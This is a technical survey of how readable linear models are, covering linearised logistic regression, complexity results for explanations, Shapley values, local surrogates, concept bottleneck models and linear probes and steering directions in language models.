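with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The coefficients need no refitting, because each is simply divided by 5.2. Dervovic and colleagues prove that, of all functions made of three straight pieces, this one has the smallest total squared distance from the sigmoid. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so one more unit adds 31 percentage points for Alice and Bob alike. The sigmoid's slope at the decision boundary is 1/4, the source of the divide-by-four rule, and the line is a little flatter because it has to fit a wider range.

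| | Alice before | Alice after | Bob before | Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Linearised model | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

The sloping line ends where z is about −2.6 or 2.6, where the logistic probabilities are 0.07 and 0.93. Below this range the output is exactly 0, and above it the output is exactly 1. The linearised probability is never more than 7 percentage points from the logistic one, but it is 0 for both a risk of 6 per cent and a risk of 1 in 1,000. In the exam model, a pupil with no tuition or homework has z = −3 and gets a probability of 0 instead of 0.047.

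On public data about loans and bankruptcies, linearising a plain logistic regression did not measurably change how well it ranked cases by risk. This is expected, because the line keeps the order of any two cases unless both end up at 0 or both at 1. Two more elaborate additive models lost 0.003 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Predicted probabilities also matched actual frequencies slightly less well. On data from the Lending Club, a company that arranged loans between individuals, about 80 per cent of the elaborate models' linearised predictions were exactly 0 or 1, so a lender that sets interest rates by risk could hardly use them.

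### What the practitioners could do

Dervovic and colleagues tested both versions on AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm. They invited 101 people, of whom 46 responded, and analysed responses from the 36 who completed the practice questions and answered more than 35 per cent of the real ones.

Each question showed a logistic model with two features and its linearised version, labelled only as Model B and Model A. Respondents saw the coefficients, one input and each model's output for that input. One feature then changed by a stated amount, and respondents had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and whether by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer that they didn't know the size.

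Respondents were slightly better at identifying the direction of the change with the linearised model than with the logistic model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points for the gain in correct answers. A small gain makes sense, because the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in both models. The gain was larger for the size of the change, with an interval of 23 to 50 points. Most answers about size were correct for the linearised model, while for the logistic model "don't know" was the most common answer and correct answers were the least common.

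When asked which model was easier to use, 13 people chose the linearised one and one chose the logistic one, but the most common answer was "neither". Many respondents therefore read the linearised coefficients correctly without feeling sure that they had.

Respondents did not know what kind of model they were looking at. To get the size right for the logistic model, they had to work out from three practice examples that a sigmoid lay between the coefficients and the output. For the linearised model they only had to multiply and add, which most people would try first. The survey is good evidence that publishing logistic coefficients alone misleads even practitioners. It is weaker evidence about people who know the model is logistic and have a calculator, and a bank that publishes its weights could also publish the formula.

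### Questions that an algorithm can answer

An applicant refused by a bank may care less about the model's coefficients than about what would have changed the decision. A computer can work that out, and interpretability can also be defined by how much computation this takes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question falls in a strictly lower complexity class for the first than for the second.

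A complexity class groups problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. In polynomial time, the easiest class here, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the hard classes, every known exact method takes exponentially many steps in the worst cases, and most theorists believe that no exact method can avoid this.

The definition is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever z is zero or more, where

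z = −7 + 5 × late payment + 4 × high debt + 4 × new account − 3 × steady job

and every feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An applicant with a late payment, high debt, a new account and no steady job has z = 6, so the bank refuses. A logistic or probit model with these coefficients and a cutoff of 0.5 would make the same decisions, since only the sign of z matters.

The smallest change that flips the decision takes three steps to find:

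1. Work out how much z would fall if each feature changed. The answers are 5 for the late payment, 4 for high debt, 4 for the new account and 3 for the missing job, since gaining a job would subtract 3.
2. Change the feature with the largest fall. Without the late payment, z is 1 and the bank still refuses.
3. Change the feature with the next largest fall. Without high debt as well, z is −3 and the bank accepts.

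The smallest sufficient change involves two features, because z starts at 6 and the largest fall from a single change is 5. The same reasoning works for any number of features, because in a linear model the fall from changing one feature does not depend on the others. In a neural network the fall depends on the other features, so the best pair of changes may contain neither of the two best single changes.

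The same ranking gives the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. If we know only the late payment and high debt, z could be as low as −7 + 5 + 4 − 3 = −1, and the bank might have accepted. Adding the new account raises the lowest possible value to 3, so these three features guarantee the refusal whether or not the applicant has a job.

The hardest of the three questions concerns probability: with some features fixed, what share of the possible completions leads to a refusal? Here are the answers for the example:

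| Fixed features | Completions | Refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| Late payment | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Late payment, high debt | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Late payment, high debt, new account | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

With four features one can list every case, but with 50 there are about 10^15 cases, and ranking the features does not help with the count. Barceló and colleagues prove that this counting problem is in the same hard class for linear classifiers as for neural networks.

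That tie depends on how precisely the weights are written. If they are small whole numbers, an algorithm can go through the features one at a time and record how many combinations reach each total. With 500 features and whole-number weights between −10 and 10, there are at most 5,001 totals, so the count takes about 2.5 million additions instead of a list of all 2^500 combinations. The point scores described earlier have such weights. The count for a linear classifier can also be approximated efficiently. Under the usual assumptions, neither shortcut is available for neural networks in general.

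For decision trees, the share of completions is easy to compute, but the smallest sufficient set is hard to compute. By this definition, neither linear models nor trees are more interpretable overall. Barceló and colleagues say they offer the definition only as a formal counterpart to common beliefs about which models are readable, not as the right definition.

### Explanations that are exact but too long

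An exact explanation of a linear model's decision can be easy to compute and still be useless to a person. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear classifier with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, every other has a weight of 1, and the model says yes when the total reaches 1,250. If all the features are present, the smallest set that guarantees a yes contains the first feature and any 250 others. But if only the first is fixed and the rest are decided by coin flips, the total still reaches 1,250 with a probability above 0.999999, so listing the other 250 adds almost no certainty.

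Psychological research cited in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) suggests that people can handle only four or five interacting elements at once, which is a reason to accept a shorter explanation that holds with high probability. Finding the shortest one for an exact probability is hard even for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that it becomes easy if the required probability may shift slightly, for instance from 95 per cent to 94.9997 per cent, and they know of no other class of models with such a result. Their method treats the features the explanation leaves out as independent coin flips, which real applicants' features are not, so an explanation that holds for 95 per cent of random combinations could hold for far fewer actual people.

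Koriche and colleagues limit the number of features in advance and give each one a weight, so the explanation also shows direction and size. In their example, a borrower pays 8 per cent interest, and the explanation assigns −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history. The weights must add up to the model's output. The method works for any model, but finding the best such explanation for a neural network is harder than answering any of the questions in the loan example.

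### Weights that never change a decision

The questions so far concern one applicant, but an auditor may want to know which features matter for anyone. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study the smallest set of features that determines the decision for every possible input. For linear classifiers with yes-or-no features, finding this set is coNP-complete, so a single counterexample quickly shows that a set is too small, but no quick general way is known to confirm that a set is large enough. The problem is in the same complexity class for neural networks, so linear models have no advantage on this question.

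A feature with a non-zero weight may never affect a decision, so the answer need not include every such feature. Suppose the bank adds a fifth feature, a recent change of address, with a weight of 0.5. It can turn an acceptance into a refusal only if the other four features bring z to at least −0.5 but below zero. Their weights are whole numbers, so z is never in that range and the new feature changes nobody's outcome. With a weight of 1 it would matter, because an applicant with a late payment, high debt and a steady job has z = −1 before the new feature is added.

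Finding out whether a feature matters therefore means checking whether some combination of the other weights falls in a narrow range. This is a form of the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem, which explains the result. The table of totals used to count completions also solves this problem quickly when the weights are small whole numbers. A lender's rounded score is therefore easy to audit this way, but the same model with weights to ten decimal places may not be.

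Bassan and colleagues also find the opposite pattern in decision trees and neural networks, where the smallest set for all inputs is easier to find than the smallest set for one. There is only one minimal set for all inputs, whereas a single decision can have exponentially many. In the table of results, "hard" covers several classes of different difficulty.

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Neural network |
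|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips a decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set that guarantees one decision | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Share of completions that keep a decision | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set that determines all decisions | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The last row changes if features are continuous. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show that in additive models with smooth curves, which include linear models, a continuous feature is redundant only if its curve is zero everywhere. In a linear model, that means its weight is zero, so the weights are enough to identify the redundant features.

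### Shapley values and the sigmoid

Shapley values, one of the most common ways to explain an individual prediction, divide the prediction among the features. Computing them requires the model's average output when some features are known and the others vary. For linear regression with independent features, this average is the output with the unknown features set to their average values.

In a logistic regression, the average probability generally can't be found by computing the probability at the average input. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for independent features, computing exact Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. It also proves that the average probability from a logistic regression is as hard to compute as the share of completions, even if every feature is equally likely to be yes or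 no.

The problem disappears on the log-odds scale because the model is linear there. Converting to probabilities is therefore computationally demanding for an algorithm as well as confusing for a person. The difficulty is smaller for the algorithm, because the proof concerns exact values in the worst case, and a computer can closely estimate an average probability by sampling random inputs.

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) reports the same contrast for models with a curve for each feature. When the curves are smooth or the features take only a few fixed values, Shapley values are easy to compute for a numerical prediction but hard to compute for a yes-or-no decision. If the features take only a few fixed values, storing the weights at lower precision makes the computation for yes-or-no decisions manageable.

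*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for linear regression, the version of the Shapley value that follows the function stays easy to compute under a broad family of distributions with dependent features. The version that follows the correlations in the data becomes hard to compute, even when the distribution is just a finite data set. Van den Broeck and colleagues had already found that this second version can be hard to compute even for a model that only returns one of its features, so the difficulty there comes entirely from the data.

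### Where the two kinds of test disagree

The user studies measured how particular people used models with two or eight features. The theorems describe how the required computation grows as the number of features increases without limit, so they do not distinguish between models that small. A computer can quickly check all 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no features, even for a neural network. People found eight coefficients much harder to use than two, although both models belong to the same class.

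By contrast, nobody could work through a linear classifier with 1,000 features by hand, but an algorithm can almost instantly find the smallest change to an input that alters its prediction. Definitions based on a human reader overlook this advantage of linear models, which applies when a computer does the work and the reader receives only the answer. Neither user study tested whether people understand such an answer better than the coefficients.

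The link function also affects people and algorithms differently. A logistic model and its linearised version have the same decision boundary at 0.5, so the smallest change that crosses it is the same for both and equally easy for an algorithm to find. The practitioners did far better with the linearised version because they had to predict how much the probability would change.

No complexity result covers the mistakes in the flat-price experiments, because these results concern only the function, and noticing that three bathrooms are wrong for a one-bedroom flat requires knowing something about flats. The algorithm in the loan example has the same limit. It correctly reports that the bank would have accepted the applicant without the late payment and the high debt, but the applicant can only pay off the debt, not undo the late payment. With the late payment still on record, clearing the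 debt leaves z at 2, so the applicant also needs a steady job, which brings z to −1.

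## Linear models as the readable part of larger AI systems

Neural networks usually predict from images and text far better than a regression does, because these data do not come as a short table of named features. Several designs combine a network with a linear model so that readers still have coefficients to inspect. The meaning of those coefficients depends on whether the linear model produces the system's output or only describes it.

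### Local surrogates

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. The best-known method, LIME, dates from 2016 and works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input by changing its features at random.
2. Run the complicated model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, with larger weights for copies closer to the original.
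4. Fit a linear regression to the outputs using these weights.

Each coefficient estimates how much the model's output changes, on average, as one feature changes near the input being explained. The regression is fit to the model's output, so its coefficients describe how the model behaves, not how the features relate to real-world outcomes.

The fitted coefficients also depend on how far "near" extends, which the user chooses. Suppose a model with one feature computes x³ − 3x, and we want to explain its output at x = 0. If the weighted copies of the input follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation s, the fitted slope is the average of 3x² − 3 over that distribution, or 3s² − 3. This is −2.25 for s = 0.5, zero for s = 1 and 9 for s = 2. Users who chose these three widths would report, respectively, that the feature lowers the output, has no effect on it and raises it, all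 for the same model and input.

Correlated features add a second ambiguity because several sets of coefficients can then fit the same local behaviour equally well, as Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) point out in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*. If a model uses only x1 but x2 equals x1 in every copy, the coefficients 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.5. Changing each feature independently removes the ambiguity but produces copies unlike any real case.

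Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, found that explanations can also change when the prediction barely does. When they added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the network's predicted probability moved by at most 0.0001, yet several explanation methods gave visibly different results. LIME was among the least stable methods in their tests, but they drew only 100 samples per explanation, so some of the instability may come from random sampling.

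Unlike the coefficients of a regression, a surrogate's coefficients hold only near one input, and the system it explains does not use them to compute anything.

### Networks that output the coefficients

In the second design the coefficients do produce the prediction. A neural network reads the input x and outputs a coefficient for each feature, and the system then computes the weighted sum

f(x) = θ(x) · x = θ1(x)x1 + θ2(x)x2 + … + θk(x)xk

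Contextualized models, discussed earlier, work similarly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derived this form from linear regression, which they consider interpretable because its features are measurements, each coefficient gives a signed contribution, and the contributions are added together. They warn that if θ depends on x without further constraints, the model is "surely no more interpretable" than any deep network, even though these properties still seem to hold.

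Almost any function can be written as a weighted sum θ(x) · x if the coefficients can vary with the input. For any network f, setting θ(x) = f(x) × x/(x · x) makes the sum equal f(x) for every input except x = 0. The network f computes the prediction, and the coefficients only divide it among the features in proportion to the squares of their values.

The formula does not determine the coefficients either. Suppose f(x) = x1x2 and the input is (2, 3), so the prediction is 6. The coefficients could be (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1.5, 1), which credit the whole prediction to x1, the whole prediction to x2, or half to each. The actual slopes at this point are 3 for x1 and 2 for x2. The product rule shows where the difference comes from:

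slope of f in x1 = θ1(x) + x1 × (slope of θ1 in x1) + x2 × (slope of θ2 in x1)

With θ(x) = (x2/2, x1/2) and x2 = 3, the derivative of the prediction θ(x)·x with respect to x1 is 1.5 + 0 + 3 × 0.5 = 3. Raising x1 changes the prediction directly and also changes the coefficient of x2. A reader can treat θ1 as the effect of x1 only if the last two terms are small, so the coefficients must change slowly compared with the features.

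Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty to the training objective. When the features are the raw inputs, the penalty is the length of the difference between θ(x) and the slopes of f. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.1 per cent without the penalty to 98.7 per cent with the strongest one they tried. On criminal-justice data, where the task was to predict a company's risk scores for defendants, their network reached 82.0 per cent accuracy, against 78.5 for logistic regression. With the penalty, two defendants who differed only in recorded race received consistent explanations.

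A small penalty does not quite guarantee that the coefficient θ changes slowly. If f(x) = |x|, then θ is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. It equals the slope of f everywhere except at x = 0, so the penalty is zero, but θ still jumps from −1 to 1 at that point.

For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace the pixels with a few learned concepts and describe each concept by the training images that activate it most. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that the prediction then depends on two black boxes, one that produces the concepts and one that produces the coefficients, while an ordinary network has only one.

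Their own requirement is alignment, meaning that an explanation must be what the model builds its prediction from. It has three conditions:

- the model itself produces the attributions
- a simple operation, such as a sum, turns them directly into the prediction
- the features they multiply are fully interpretable

Their networks, called PiNets, keep features that the user has chosen, such as the pixels of an image, and learn only the coefficients.

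Alignment alone does not make an explanation useful. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect triangles in simple drawings, where the correct explanation is known. One version used a basic layer to turn the network's internal features into coefficients. It classified accurately, but its coefficients located the triangles at a rate close to chance, as expected from the construction θ(x) = f(x) × x/(x · x). Versions whose layers preserve the spatial layout of the image did much better. Showing a PiNet the correct regions for 25 drawings, 3 per cent of the training set, also helped substantially.

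In a test on satellite images, a PiNet learned only from the total number of flooded and dry pixels in each image, while a network with the same architecture learned from maps that marked every pixel. The overlap between predicted and true water, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.26 for the PiNet and 0.33 for the other network. The PiNet had therefore learned roughly where the water was from the totals alone.

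Alignment and slow change are separate properties. An aligned coefficient shows how the system added up a particular prediction, but not what would happen if the feature changed, because the network would then compute new coefficients. Since every input has its own coefficients, an auditor also cannot check just one list.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses the same coefficients for every input. A network scores the input on concepts that people have named, and a linear layer computes the output from those scores alone. Suppose an invented detector of apples in photographs uses

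z = −4 + 5 × round + 2 × red

A photograph with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has z = 2.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.89. If the network gives a round apple a score of only 0.3 for roundness, a person can correct the score and recompute the prediction, which raises z from −0.9 to 2.1.

The linear layer is an ordinary logistic regression, but its features are outputs of a network rather than measurements. The coefficient 5 applies to the network's output for "round" whether or not that output tracks roundness. The three vision models that failed to rank images by redness show that such mismatches occur. Barbiero and colleagues repaired the model with the most errors, Moondream2, without retraining it. They sorted a set of example images by redness and matched each test image to the example with the most similar internal representation in the model. The resulting ranking was perfect, so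 the model's image encoder contained the information, and the errors arose when the model turned it into answers.

A concept score can also carry information unrelated to the concept it is named after. If the concept network and the linear layer are trained together, the network may learn to give apples a "round" score of 0.93 and oranges 0.91, using the difference to pass on which fruit it is instead of how round it is. To prevent this, Barbiero and colleagues train the linear layer on the annotated concept values instead of the network's scores.

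The larger difficulty is that named concepts rarely capture all the information a task needs. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With one score per concept, the linear layer of such a model has about 1.25 million weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. On held-out text, the model that used only concepts had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary language model.

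The usual remedy is a residual, a second path from the network to the output that bypasses the concepts. An unrestricted residual closed most of the gap, but changing a concept then had only about a third of its former effect on the next word, because the model could get the same information through the residual.

Barbiero and colleagues also built a version meant to preserve the concepts' influence. Its linear layer trains on its own error, and the residual learns only to correct what remains. This version had the lowest perplexity of the four concept-based models and kept about two thirds of the concepts' effect. With the residual switched off, however, its perplexity rose to the same range as the concept-only model's. The concepts do affect this model's output, but the part a reader can inspect would be a poor language model by itself.

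### Linear probes and the direction of a concept

The last design does not change the network. At each layer, a language model represents a text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression, that uses these activations as features to predict whether the text has some property, such as being true. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), researchers interpret the probe's weight vector, which is perpendicular to its decision boundary, as the direction of that property in the space of activations.

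A single weight means little here because individual activations are not named variables. Researchers instead use the whole weight vector, either to detect the concept by computing the weighted sum of the activations, or to steer the model by adding the vector to the activations while it generates text. A simpler candidate for this vector is the mean difference, which is the average activations of texts with the concept minus the average of texts without it.

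The two directions differ when activations are correlated within each class. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. In texts with the concept, the first is higher by 1 on average and the second by 0.5, so the mean difference is (1, 0.5). The formula for two normal classes, w = Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0), gives weights in the ratio 1 : −0.5. The second weight is negative because when the first activation is higher by 1 for reasons unrelated to the concept, the second is higher by 0.8 on average, so a rise of only 0.5 is evidence for the concept. The weights cancel noise that the activations share, as with the two electrodes.

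This is good for detection, but adding the vector (1, −0.5) to the activations would lower the second one, although texts with the concept have higher values of it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the directions between these two extremes. They add a constant λ to every variance in Σ before applying the formula, as ridge regression does:

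| λ | Direction | Angle to the mean difference | Chance of ranking two texts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.50) | 53° | 0.79 |
| 1 | (1, 0.13) | 19° | 0.75 |
| 10 | (1, 0.44) | 3° | 0.73 |
| Mean difference | (1, 0.50) | 0° | 0.73 |

The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The figures are for the invented example.

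In real models the angle can be much larger. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on two language models that were reasoning step by step. Each probe predicted whether inserting the activations from one step into a run without reasoning would produce the correct answer. The median cosine between the mean difference and the probe's pattern was 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The median cosine between the probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for one language model and 0.23 for the other.

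The weights were also less stable than the mean difference. When Mehrafarin and Konstas refitted each probe five times on different questions, the median cosine of the least similar pair was 0.82 and 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the mean difference. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) found a similar gap when comparing directions fitted to separate halves of the topics. For English text in one model, agreement between the halves was 0.86 for the mean difference and 0.52 for the probe weights. For Yoruba, the mean difference reached only 0.11, so it is not reliable in every language.

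The logistic weights and the difference between the class means sometimes point in nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and for honesty in one of them. For honesty in the other model, the classes overlapped more and the cosine was 0.80. The penalty may also matter, because a strong ridge penalty pulls the logistic weights towards the mean difference. Without a penalty, a few hundred texts with thousands of activations are almost always perfectly separable, and the weights then drift towards the boundary with the widest margin. The "direction of truth" from a probe therefore depends partly on how the analyst fitted it.

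### Which direction changes behaviour

Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased a model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measured how much it shifted a model towards positive words after a review. Stronger steering has larger effects overall, so they compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

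Detection worked best at a λ close to the average variance of the activations, where the chance of ranking two texts correctly was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives a direction close to the mean difference. This pattern held for both concepts in all three models. It also held in 59 of 60 combinations of concept, model and layer when the comparison was repeated at ten layers.

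The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two beat the latter by 27 to 56 per cent. But the sentiment detector was trained on complete reviews, while the steering used different prompts. When the texts matched, this advantage shrank in one model and disappeared in the other two. A simple calculation, based on the assumption that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects behaviour, correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases.

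Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a more extreme gap. They gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions from a developer and a user, for example to answer in JSON, a data format, or in plain text. On four such conflicts, the model obeyed the developer in 13.2 per cent of coherent answers. They then added different directions to its activations:

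| Direction added | Coherent answers that obeyed the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Mean difference adjusted for covariance, the best detector | 16% |
| Logistic probe for one conflict | 11 to 26% |
| Average of the four logistic probes | 53% |

Averaging the probes may help because the noise each one cancels varies by conflict, while what they share remains. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain mean difference, so their experiment does not compare it with the probes. They also had to exclude broken text. One setting appeared to raise obedience to 28 per cent, but 98 per cent of its answers were repetitive loops.

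A mean difference can mix a concept with the circumstances in which researchers measured it. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) computed one from a model's yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer was correct. Adding this direction shifted the log-odds of the verdict "correct" by 2.4 per unit when the model answered yes or no, 1.3 when it answered A or B, and 0.5 when the letters swapped meanings. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the direction affects the verdict, but much of it reflects the answer format.

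A readable concept may also have no single direction that controls it. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, Mehrafarin and Konstas raised one model's accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent by turning its activations towards a direction built separately for each question. They needed the correct answers to build these directions, so a user could not obtain this gain. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 per cent, although the probes for those tasks ranked activations correctly 84 per cent of the time.

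Detecting a concept with a probe requires its own controls, because the probe can succeed by picking up something simpler than the concept. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' data, a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions predicted the winner with 80 per cent accuracy, while the best probe reached 97 per cent. Most of the probe's evidence about how the model resolves a conflict is therefore in that 17-point difference.

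Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that the mean difference was among the best methods for detecting concepts in two Gemma models, so it is not always the weaker detector. This may not conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's result, because Wu and colleagues took the highest score over all the words of a text, whereas Sadeghi and Becker used the activations at the last word, which separated their classes better. For steering, Wu and colleagues found that writing the request into the prompt worked better than any method that changed the activations.

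### When readability carries over to the whole system

A reader can draw conclusions about a whole system from its linear part if that part computes the output, its inputs mean what the reader thinks they mean, and its coefficients stay the same under the changes the reader is considering.

| Condition | Local surrogate | Input-dependent coefficients | Concept bottleneck | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
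| The linear part computes the output | No | Yes | Yes, unless there is a residual | No |
| Its inputs have a clear meaning | Yes, if the user chooses readable features | Yes for given features, doubtful for learned ones | Only if the scores match the names | No |
| The coefficients are the same for every input | No | No, but they can change slowly | Yes | Yes |

A concept bottleneck model with a residual still has a readable decision whenever the residual is too small to change it. If the decision depends on the sign of z and the concepts contribute 2.0, a residual of −0.4 leaves the decision unchanged, but one of −2.5 reverses it. A developer could report how often the residual reverses the decision, which would be more informative to a user than the coefficients.

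When a probe is used only to flag texts, it computes the output. Its weights are then the whole final step, and the detection direction is the right one to use. A steering experiment is needed only to support the claim that the language model itself uses that direction.

Even a system that meets all three conditions has the usual problems of regression, including unstable weights and suppressors when concept scores are correlated. The layer has 623 concepts and a separate set of weights for each of 2,000 tokens, so a person can check the weights for one token but not the whole layer.
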